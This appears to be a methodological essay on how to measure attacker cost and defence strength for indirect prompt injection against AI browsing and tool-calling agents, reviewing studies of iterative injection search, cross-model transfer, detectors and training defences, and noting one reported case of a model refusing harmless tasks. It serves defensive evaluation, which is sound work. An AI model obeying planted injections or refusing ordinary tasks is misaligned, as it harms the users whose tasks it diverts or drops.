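Writing and revising the injected text uses tokens from the attacker's model. Running the agent uses tokens from the target model and a browser, and usually takes the most time. Judging the result takes almost no compute if a rule can check the website's final state, and otherwise takes another model call.

Syros and colleagues timed one successful search on the forum, which took about 15 minutes. Starting and restoring the websites took 5 minutes 22 seconds, and running the target agent took 5 minutes 8 seconds. Testing and refining candidate texts took about 2 minutes, and the step listed as generating the text took 2 seconds. If each of the 55 searches had taken 15 minutes, the average would have been about 46 minutes of machine time per working text. The actual average is probably higher, because failed searches tend to go through more rounds.

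Their results also show how many rounds of refinement the working texts needed.

| Refinements allowed | Working texts found in 55 searches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 |
| 5 | 18 |

Half of the working texts needed no refinement, but finding them still took more than one query. Before planting anything, the system runs the agent on the user's task, and separately on the attacker's goal as if it were an ordinary request. It then puts a placeholder on the page and runs the agent again to see where the text will appear in the model's input. Next, it tries candidate texts in single requests to the model behind the agent, which takes less compute than a full browsing run. Only a promising candidate gets the full run that counts as round zero. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* warns about this problem of counting several exchanges with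 the target as a single "query".

The curve flattens partly because a search ends when it has tried every promising place on the page. More refinement might have helped some of those searches.

The attacker does all of this in private, which takes computing time but leaves no trace on the target site. The attacker needs a copy of the agent and a way to record its exchanges with the model, but only an ordinary user account to plant the finished text. The kettle seller can search only on the live site, where the shoppers pay to run the agents, so he doesn't pay for computing but has to put up with the waiting and public failures described earlier.

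### How much revision adds

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger search, with 1,024 tasks, seven agents and up to 64 attempts for each combination of task and agent. Each search began with an existing injection, usually one observed on a live website. Three models wrote the revisions, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, also examined each failure. The models could change the wording, format and position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

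Revising only the latest failure can produce many versions of one bad idea. The system therefore keeps an archive of earlier attempts, grouped by strategy and by which part of the goal the agent hadn't carried out. It favours groups whose attempts came close to succeeding, gives a bonus to groups it has rarely tried, and occasionally starts again from the original text and the best attempts so far.

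| Target agent | Unrevised text, all goals | Revised text, state-changing goals | Revised text, answer-only goals | Revised text, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
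| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

An answer-only goal changes what the agent tells the user, while a state-changing goal requires the agent to alter something, such as a file, message or setting. The published percentages are consistent with 700 answer-only tasks and 291 state-changing ones, which leaves 33 tasks in neither group. Since most tasks have answer-only goals, the overall rate mainly reflects those. The kettle seller needs the agent to place an order, which changes state, so his chance of success against GPT-5.5 is closer to 29% than to 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker achieved a state-changing goal in only 23 of the 291 tasks.

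Some of the gap between the two kinds of goal could come from the way Chen and colleagues judged them. Software checks state changes directly in the sandbox, while a language model judges the answers. The search stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to pass a failed answer. If a judge wrongly passed 0.5% of failed answers, 27% of tasks with 64 failed attempts would be counted as successes. Chen and colleagues make the judge quote the part of the answer that proves success, which should keep such errors rare. Any study with a large attempt limit should still have a person check a sample of the runs judged successful.

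The set-up also makes each attempt easier than it would be in ordinary browsing. The agent receives the page as text, with the injection already in it, and acts through tools for files, mail and messages. It doesn't have to click through a site to find the page, so none of the 64 attempts fails because the agent didn't reach it.

How much searching an attacker has to do depends heavily on the task. The attacker succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, although it searched for a separate text for each agent. If success on one agent were independent of success on another, the rates in the table would predict about 127 such tasks. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on about 90% of those it also succeeded against every other agent. An evaluator who happens to choose easy tasks will therefore find that attacking any of the agents takes little searching.

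The 64 attempts are only part of the attacker's cost. According to the paper's appendix, the searches start with an "initial memory" and a "transfer bank", which suggests that they draw on earlier attacks. Chen and colleagues don't report the tokens, time or money spent on building these or on the attempts.

### What a person's draft is worth

An unrevised text can still be good. A person who writes for one particular page has already done some of the searching in their head, whereas Chen and colleagues' starting texts came from other pages and other attackers.

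In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested injected texts meant to make an agent carry private information from one website to another. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops a script on one website from reading data that belongs to another. An agent can get around it by remembering what it read on the first site and typing it into the second. In the test, the user has the agent handle private information on one page, such as a bank account page, and then visit another page where the attacker has planted text. The attack succeeds if the agent enters exactly the information the attacker wanted into that second page.

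Texts that the researchers wrote by hand for each kind of page succeeded in 99 of 150 runs against the browser ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5. The copied texts in BrowseSafe++ succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against the same model. The two tests differ in their goals, pages and software, so the drafting alone can't account for the whole gap. But a count of failed attempts would leave out the work of writing the texts by hand, because nobody recorded how long it took or how many drafts the researchers threw away.

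The researchers then compared their own texts with ones optimised using an adapted version of TAP, the search method that Hofer and colleagues also tested. They used GPT-5.4 to write and score the candidates. Each candidate needed a complete run through both pages. The rates below are averages over ten kinds of private page, with 100 runs planned for each kind.

| Agent and model | Page with the planted text | Handwritten | Optimised |
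|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | imitation of Reddit | 20% | 54% |
| VisualWebArena agent, o3 | imitation of Discord | 95% | 86% |

Optimisation helped most where the handwritten text was weak. On an imitation of Google Forms, the handwritten text already succeeded in 98% of runs against BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, so optimisation could add at most two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that optimised text achieves higher success rates than handwritten text, which holds for most of their combinations but not for the older agent in the table. The exception is surprising because a search that included the handwritten text among its candidates could have kept it. One possible explanation is that the search accepted a candidate that happened to work in its test run but would fail in many later runs. Testing each finalist several times would reduce this problem, but every test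 requires another full run.

The researchers had to operate the closed browsers, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, by hand, so they tested them only with handwritten texts and ran each combination three times instead of 100. An attacker who can't automate the target has to spend working time on each attempt, and that can limit a search long before the price of tokens does.

### Success after k attempts

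If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives success rates of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15 on a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after 15 would be about 3%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a first-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

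The likely reason is that some cases are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in one case out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate is 0.2% after one attempt but only 2.6% after 15, because more attempts don't help in those nine cases. Whenever the chance of success varies between cases, at least one success in several independent attempts is less likely than the formula predicts from the average.

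Revision has the opposite effect because the attacker learns from each failure. Chen and colleagues report attack success against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, without a detector, at three limits on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula, starting from 4.00% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 27.9% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 92.7% |

The formula fits almost perfectly at 1 and 64 attempts, but it is wrong by 51 percentage points at 8. Among tasks the attacker hadn't yet solved, the chance of success was 4% on the first attempt, roughly 20% per attempt from the second to the eighth, and about 2% per attempt after that. The first few revisions helped a lot, and the tasks still unsolved after them were much harder.

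The average number of attempts depends on how unsolved tasks are counted. Chen and colleagues report an average of 9.73 for this agent, counting each unsolved task as 64 attempts. That corresponds to about 9,960 attempts in total, of which the 66 unsolved tasks account for 4,224, or 42%. A working text took about six attempts on average across the 958 solved tasks, or 10.4 if the attempts on unsolved tasks are included. Raising the 64-attempt limit would increase the 9.73 average even if the attacker solved no more tasks.

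These totals also bound how much an attacker gains by persisting. With a limit of eight attempts, the attacker would have made between 4 and 8 attempts per working text. Continuing to 64 produced another 150 working texts, at 26 to 44 attempts each. An attacker who doesn't care which task succeeds therefore does better to give up early and move on to another, while one who wants a particular victim has to accept the higher number of attempts and may still fail.

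### What people spent in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition in which people wrote the injection texts. Over about three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once every 31 attempts. Most of the 41 scenarios involved tool-calling or coding agents, and only 8 had an agent operating a graphical interface. The success rate in those 8 was 3.13%, or about one in 32 attempts.

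Models varied widely around the average. Attacks succeeded about once in 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about once in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models they tested.

Three details of the counting affect the figure of 31:

- **Drafts.** Participants could try a text, read the agent's response, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Counting only submissions would give 8 attempts per success instead of 31.
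- **Repeats.** The organisers removed exact duplicates of a text aimed at the same model and scenario. Running one text again until it works therefore doesn't show up as extra attempts.
- **Concealment.** In most scenarios, a success required the agent both to carry out the harmful action and to hide it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about once in 6 attempts, twice as often as it met both conditions.

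The definition of success affects the estimate even more. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and beat it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. That is about 200 attempts per success but more than 900 per scenario beaten, because many successes came in scenarios that someone had already beaten. The larger number is the better estimate for an attacker with one fixed goal, though it is too low for the 24 scenarios that nobody beat.

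In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of the slowdown seen with Flash-Lite. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues' search leaves a task once it succeeds there, so only hard tasks remain, whereas participants in the competition could switch scenarios at any time and reuse a text that worked.

The rules favoured the attacker, because participants saw the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The kettle seller has neither advantage and would probably need more attempts. The $40,000 prize pool comes to less than $5 per success, but this doesn't measure the cost of the labour, because most of the work went unpaid and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

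### Attempts that differ in price

A count of attempts treats them all the same, whether a person types the text, a small model writes it or a long analysis precedes it. *AutoPI*, which tests tool-calling agents rather than web agents, therefore compares attack methods using equal amounts of computing instead of equal numbers of attempts. Including training, an attempt takes 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor) with its own method and between 2.9 and 14.5 with three rivals. At 50 attempts each, the slowest rival would have used 24 times as much computing as *AutoPI*'s method.

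Those figures depend on how the researchers divided the cost of training among attempts. Two of the three rival methods, including PIMiner, train before the attack, so, as with PISmith, their cost per attempt falls as more attempts share that training. Comparing the methods by elapsed time can also give a different result from comparing them by processor time. In the first section, PIMiner's throughput is about one-fiftieth of *AutoPI*'s, a wider gap than any of these cost figures suggest.

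A thorough search can overstate what an attacker would spend, even when all the computing costs are counted. *AutoPI* looks for many different ways to break an agent, so it writes an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, which belong to 34 broader techniques, and then reworks the ones that fail. That range is useful for training or testing a model, but an attacker needs only one text that works. *AutoPI* also reports that starting from a strong existing text takes fewer attempts but finds fewer techniques.

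A poor search also overstates the attacker's search cost. *AutoPI* cites a Google test, also on tool use, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique but evidently didn't use it enough. Measured search cost reflects the best method the researchers tried, and a better method would lower it without any change to the agent.

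Each common unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement rounds | revisions after the first full run | earlier runs of the agent and single requests to its model |
| Judged submissions | texts the attacker chose to enter | drafts tried and dropped |
| Attempts | full runs of the target agent | training, the attacker's model and human work |
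| Attacker-model tokens | text the attacker's model reads and writes | the target's tokens and the time its runs take |
| GPU-seconds | work on the researchers' own processors | models rented from another company, and human work |
| Money | everything with a price | unpaid work, and changes in prices |

No single unit measures everything an attacker uses, so a study should publish raw counts and let readers apply their own prices. It should report the number of full runs and the limit on them, requests sent to the target's model outside those runs, the attacker's model's input and output tokens, hours of human work, and any training, along with the number of cases that shared it. The totals should include failed searches, and the study should state how many there were.

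Failed searches can make up most of the cost of a working text. In the kettle review example, suppose each attempt in a private copy of the shop costs $0.20 to run the agent and $0.05 to write the text and judge the result. If the search solves half of its tasks in six attempts each and gives up on the others after 64, a solved task costs $1.50 and an abandoned one $16. There is one abandoned task for every solved one, so each working text costs $17.50, about twelve times the cost of a successful search alone.

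### Reusing a text on other agents

An attacker can recover the cost of an expensive search by using the resulting text many times. The seller's review stays on the page, where every shopper's agent can read it, but those agents run on different models, so the value of his text depends on how well it works on models he never tested.

The competition's organisers reran 2,679 successful texts on 15 models. The texts succeeded in 2.5% of cases on Claude Opus 4.5 and in 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. A text that had worked on a model didn't always work on it again, though the repeat rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT families.

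Texts that worked on a resistant model were the most likely to work on other models. The 44 that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of cases. The texts that worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded in 25% to 64% of cases on the weaker models, but none worked on Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues' result with tool-calling agents fits this pattern, since the texts they optimised on small open models failed against GPT-5.

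The competition paper suggests that texts which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses that many models share. Another possible explanation is that the 44 texts come from easier scenarios, since they come only from the minority in which anyone beat Opus 4.5. The BrowseSafe++ results make this plausible, because on nearly every task where attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, they also succeeded against all the other agents. Running the texts from both sources on the same scenarios would show whether the texts are stronger or the tasks are easier. Participants could also adapt a text from one model to another during the competition, which would inflate the transfer rates.

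Some texts also worked across goals with only small changes. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical texts from one participant, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They present the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. Once someone has found such a template, adapting it to another goal takes little more than filling in the details, so attempts per success fall even though the models haven't changed.

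If a search takes k attempts and agents then open the page V times, with an average success rate of r per visit, the search cost per success is

k / (V × r)

Suppose one text took 200 attempts to find and works on 60% of visits, while another took 12 attempts and works on 20%. After 1,000 visits, the first has required 0.33 search attempts per success and the second 0.06, but the first has produced 600 successes and the second 200. The 188 additional attempts led to 400 additional successes, which makes them worthwhile for an attacker who expects that many visits. Over five visits, the same additional attempts would lead to only two more successes.

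A text also loses value when developers replace their models. The competition texts succeeded in 45% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a drop of almost two thirds. The formula should therefore count only visits made before the next model change or before a moderator removes the text.

An attacker can also copy a text that is already on the web and spend nothing on finding one. If the lowest success rate for the unrevised texts in BrowseSafe++ held on a live page, 1,000 visits would still produce about five successes.

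## Measuring how much a defence raises the attacker's cost

A filter that recognises injection texts already circulating on the web forces the attacker to search for a new one instead of copying. If the filter also stops most revised texts, the search takes longer. To find out how much longer, an evaluator has to run the search against the agent both with and without the filter.

The evaluator runs the same attacker on the same tasks with the same limit on attempts, once without the defence and once with it, and records the attempt on which the attacker first succeeded at each task. S₀(k) is the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded within k attempts without the defence, and S₁(k) is the share with it. The two curves allow two comparisons:

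attacks prevented within k attempts = S₀(k) − S₁(k)

cost multiplier at success rate s = k₁(s) / k₀(s)

Here k₀(s) and k₁(s) are the numbers of attempts at which the curves reach s. The number of attacks prevented is useful to a defender who knows roughly how long attackers persist. The cost multiplier is closer to what this kind of study is meant to measure, because it shows how many times as many attempts the attacker needs for the same result. It can't be calculated from a study that reports success at only one attempt limit.

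Keeping the attacker the same is harder than keeping the tasks the same. Attackers often start with a library of earlier texts, and if they built it against the undefended agent, none of those texts had to get past the defence. Starting the searches against the defended and undefended agents from the same library is fair, but the comparison measures the defence when it is new. The attacker's cost will probably fall as attackers collect texts that get past the defence.

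A defence can also make the agent complete fewer tasks, run more slowly or become more expensive for its users. To measure these effects, the evaluator runs the agent on clean pages with and without the defence and compares how many tasks it completes and how much time and money it spends per page.

### A detector in front of the agent

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they trained on pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. The detector checks each page before the agent reads it. It scores the page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeps the highest score, so moving the injection elsewhere on the page doesn't help the attacker much. If the detector flags the page, the agent receives a notice that the page was blocked and carries on with the task.

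The agent was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and both searches used the same 1,024 tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Success without the detector | Success with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 16 | – | 69.63% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The detector prevented attacks on 18.6% of tasks when the attacker had eight attempts, but on only 9.4% when it had 64. Without the detector, the attacker reached a 78.91% success rate in eight attempts. With it, the attacker was still below that rate after 16 attempts but had passed it by 64, so the detector multiplied the number of attempts needed by between two and eight. Measuring success rates between 16 and 64 attempts would narrow this range.

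The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but this figure overstates the protection because few of those injections worked anyway, and the attacker could revise the ones that failed. Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 used pages that the detector let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

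For state-changing goals, such as placing an order, the detector lowered the attack success rate after 64 attempts from 82.13% to 66.67%. The guarded agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks of this kind. In the kettle example, the seller's attack would fail more often, but if the agent did order the powder, the shopper would probably still get her kettle.

Running the detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while using a frontier model as the detector costs between $18.95 and $180.61. The bigger drawback is that the detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

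That loss matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an injection from an attacker who has had eight attempts to refine it. Over 100,000 tasks, the detector would prevent about 19 attacks and cause the agent to fail about 6,600 tasks it would otherwise have completed. This might be worthwhile for an agent that can make bank transfers, but probably not for one that only looks up opening hours.

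The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold. One higher threshold cuts the share of clean pages flagged in the benchmark's Markdown format from 7.40% to 0.88%. The published scores imply that it also cuts the share of attacked pages caught from about 94% to about 84%. The test with revised attacks used a threshold close to the lower one, so it gives no cost multiplier for the higher one.

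### What a cap on attempts hides

With the detector, the average number of attempts per task, which counts every unsolved task as 64, rises from 9.73 to 16.98. This average is the area above the success curve, up to the limit:

capped mean = Σ (1 − S(k)), for k from 0 to 63

An unsolved task might have needed 65 attempts or 6,500, or it might have been impossible for this attacker. The capped mean counts every unsolved task at the cap, so it is a lower bound on the true mean, which is infinite if any task is impossible.

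The cap affects the guarded agent more, because more of its tasks remain unsolved. Its 162 unsolved tasks account for about 60% of all attempts against it, while unsolved tasks account for 42% of attempts against the unguarded agent. If the cap had been 128 and the extra attempts had solved nothing, the mean number of attempts would have been 13.9 for the unguarded agent and 27.1 for the guarded one. The ratio would have risen from 1.7 to almost 2, although neither the detector nor the attacker had changed.

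The same runs give three different averages, depending on how failures count.

| Average | Without the detector | With the detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per solved task, failures left out | 6.0 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Attempts per task, failures counted as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 | 1.7 |
| All attempts divided by the number of solved tasks | 10.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |

The last row is the best estimate for an attacker who will accept any victim. For an attacker targeting one particular victim, percentiles are more informative. In both searches, the attacker succeeded on more than half of the tasks within eight attempts, so the median is at most eight with or without the detector, and raising the limit wouldn't change it. The 90th percentile is between 9 and 64 attempts without the detector and more than 64 with it. "More than 64" can be published as is, which avoids inventing a number for the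 tasks where the attacker failed.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Leaving out failed searches can distort the result far more when the defence is strong. The clearest example comes from *SecPO*, which tests tool-calling agents rather than browsing agents. It introduces a method, also called SecPO, that trains the model on injected inputs to prefer the answer it would have given without the injection. Many of the injections come from an automated search for texts that work, so the model trains on strong attacks as well as obvious ones.

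The researchers applied the method to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and attacked it on 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from *AgentDojo*. The attacker could test up to 800 texts per pair, each in a complete run of the agent. They ran the same search against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training defence, and against two commercial models. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the last column on the assumption that every failed search used all 800 queries.

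| Target | Pairs broken, of 80 | Mean queries, successes only | Mean cost, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | 26 | $0.88 | about 210 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 | about 320 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 | about 8,570 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 | about 6,480 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 | $2.68 | about 160 |

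Among successful attacks, SecPO raised the mean number of queries from 26 to 227, or about ninefold. But this average says nothing about the 73 pairs that the attacker failed to break. Including failures, the figure is

queries per success = m + 800 × f/s

where m is the mean among successes, f is the number of failed searches and s is the number of successful ones. For SecPO, that is 227 + 800 × 73/7, or about 8,570, which is roughly 41 times the figure for the undefended model.

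These totals are upper bounds, because some searches may have stopped before 800 queries. This can happen on a related benchmark, where the search discards duplicate texts. Even if failed searches had used only 400 queries on average, the increase would still have been about 37-fold.

Averaging only over successful attacks can also make a resistant model look weak. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both have a median of 29 queries per successful attack, although the attacker broke 9 pairs on GPT-5.5 and 72 on Gemini. The attacker broke most of those 9 pairs quickly, and the median excludes the 71 pairs on GPT-5.5 that the attacker didn't break.

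Meta-SecAlign shows the opposite problem. It protected only two of the 65 pairs against 800 attempts, which makes it almost worthless by that measure, but successful attacks took about four times as many queries. An attacker limited to 30 or 40 attempts would probably have done noticeably worse against it, though only the full curve could confirm this.

#### The price of a query

The paper's summary reports that the mean cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 with SecPO. The increase over the undefended model is about 40-fold. Part of that increase comes from the price per query, which works out to about 3 cents for the undefended model and 15 cents for SecPO. The limit of 800 queries therefore allowed the attacker to spend more against SecPO.

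If failed searches cost as much per query as successful ones, the attacker spent roughly $7 per success against the undefended model and $1,300 against SecPO. These costs depend heavily on which models the attacker uses. The researchers also released a cheaper version of the search, which can test all 80 pairs at the full 800 queries for less than $200. If it broke the same seven pairs, each success would cost less than $29. Published dollar figures should therefore include the names and prices of the attacker's models.

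For the defender, training Qwen took seven hours on eight H200 processors. The training reused attacks from an earlier run that took 18 hours on sixteen. The trained model showed no clear loss on tasks without injected attacks. It completed 90.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent must change its plans according to what it reads, it completed 71.7% both before and after training.

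A defence can also change which attacks are cheapest. On DTaP, a third tool-calling benchmark with fixed attacks, attacks succeeded against the SecPO model 7.6% of the time overall, but 12.3% of the time when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task, such as a false diagnosis for a patient the agent was already diagnosing. The kettle seller might therefore do better to promote his own brand of kettle than his descaling powder. Planting text in several places didn't seem to help, as only 4 of 123 such attacks worked.

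### Defences that disrupt the user's task

Liu and colleagues tested WebTrap against five defences. Two add warnings, either in the system prompt or at every step. A third uses the attackers' technique of overriding earlier instructions to send the agent back to the user's task at each step. The last two remove suspicious segments from pages, and one of them first checks whether a page needs filtering.

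The table gives counts out of the 24 GitLab cases on the longest routes, with best-of-3 scores in brackets.

| Defence | Attacker's goal complete | Agent diverted | User's task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 (22) | 23 (23) | 18 (22) |
| Warning in the system prompt | 7 (9) | 22 (22) | 14 (21) |
| Warning at every step | 3 (4) | 22 (22) | 14 (17) |
| Return to the user's task at every step | 3 (5) | 24 (24) | 12 (21) |
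| Filter with a first check | 1 (3) | 14 (14) | 12 (17) |
| Filter on every page | 1 (1) | 9 (9) | 14 (19) |

Some of these defences appear to work or fail depending on how attack success is measured. When the agent was instructed at every step to return to the user's task, attacks still diverted it in all 24 cases, but the number of completed attacks fell from 16 to 3. The instruction may bring the agent back after it has started on the attacker's goal. The intermediate success rate, which counts diversions, does not show this benefit.

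Liu and colleagues conclude that the defences reduce attacks only by severely sacrificing usability. The evidence from these web tasks is mixed. In single runs, the agent completed four to six fewer user tasks with the defences, though with 24 cases this could partly be chance. In the best-of-3 results, a warning in the system prompt cut the attacker's successes from 22 to 9, and the agent completed one fewer user task.

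Their test with agents that browse files supports the conclusion better, at least for the filters. Both filters stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the 20 user tasks. A warning in the system prompt reduced successful attacks only from 5 to 4 in single runs, but raised the number of completed user tasks from 8 to 13.

All of these runs contained injected text, so the utility figures combine harm from the attack with harm from the defence. An attack could lower utility by diverting the agent to GitLab, and a filter could lower it by removing a useful button along with the injection. Running each defence on clean pages would show how much of the loss occurs without an attack.

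The attacker in this comparison also didn't revise the text in response to the defences. The results show how much protection each defence gives against one design, but a revised WebTrap might recover much of its lost success with only a few more attempts.

### An attacker who has studied the defence

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences against an attacker who knows how they work. The attacks are pop-ups with ordinary wording, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. Clicking the pop-up's button starts a download or opens a page the attacker controls. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that inspects only the screenshot receives what looks like a fairly normal request.

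The benchmark has 360 pages, 180 for each of two kinds of agent. Each set of 180 covers every combination of ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. Computer-use agents see only a screenshot and click at screen coordinates, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's interactive elements.

The attacker knows which inputs the defence reads, as well as its prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. After each failed attempt, a language model uses the defence's output to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance, for up to ten rounds. That output can include an explanation of why the defence raised an alarm. Detailed explanations help the people who maintain a defence, but they also help an attacker who can query it.

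Zhang and colleagues record how far each attack gets. "Diversion" means that the agent reaches the attacker's page, "engagement" that it interacts with the page, and "compromise" that it completes the harmful action, such as typing into a false login form. If the defence raises alarms, a compromise counts only if the agent completes the action before the first alarm. The average compromise rate was 91.87% across ten defence configurations for computer-use agents and 91.99% across eleven for browser-use agents.

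Even defences that inspect screenshots or check each action before it happens gave little protection, on average, against a well-informed attacker with ten rounds. The averages can't rank the defences. A defence that fails in the first round and one that fails in the tenth would both count as broken, although the second takes the attacker many more rounds to beat. Reporting the attack success rate after each round would show this difference.

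These rates also can't be compared directly with the 84.18% for BrowseSafe-Guard after 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues' attacker can display a pop-up through an advertisement slot or an overlay and controls the page behind it, so it has far more access than the kettle seller. The two studies differ in their goals and agents as well. But the attacker's knowledge of the defence probably helps explain why ten rounds were enough, and researchers testing a defence should report what the attacker knows about it alongside the limit on attempts.

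Successful pop-ups also worked on other agents without further revision, although those agents had given the attacker no feedback.

### When no attack succeeds

Sometimes the defended agent resists every attack in the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks on the model in a browser succeeded at a rate of 3.70% without safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios with them.

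The zero still leaves room for successful attacks. If each scenario had an independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in n scenarios would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 129 scenarios, this gives about 2.3%. The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives 2.9%.

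The two published rates may have different denominators. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 comes to 3.70%, so the rate without safeguards probably counts attempts or comes from a different number of scenarios. It would therefore be wrong to say that the safeguards reduced the rate by 3.70 percentage points. If attackers made several attempts in each scenario, the zero rate with safeguards is stronger evidence about single attempts than 129 runs would be, but weaker than if each attempt had used a separate scenario.

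A study with no successful attacks can report the total number of attempts, the total spent and the upper limit on the success rate instead of an average cost per success. 129 scenarios are far too few to show that the cost is infinite.

The upper limit also applies only to the attacks in the test. The SecPO model resisted all 949 fixed attacks on *AgentDojo*, and the published 95% interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 0.4%. An attacker who could search with up to 800 queries succeeded on 8.8% of the 80 benchmark pairs tested.

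No attack succeeded against Opus 5 either in that study's fixed *AgentDojo* and AgentDyn tests, but attacks succeeded in 2.2% of cases on DTaP. The researchers did not run the 800-query search against Opus 5. Its low attack success rates came with fewer completed tasks. It completed 58.2% of DTaP's user tasks under attack, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5.5, and 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks without attacks, compared with 83.3%. After inspecting the AgentDyn runs, the researchers attributed much of the shortfall there to Opus 5 refusing harmless tasks.

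An attack success rate of zero can also depend on a strict definition of success. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, followed injections that it had separately recognised as attacks on 15.83% of the pages. Chen and colleagues counted any step towards carrying out the injected instruction, including an attempted action that never took effect. Many of those runs might have counted as failures for the attacker under a rule that required the attack to succeed end to end.
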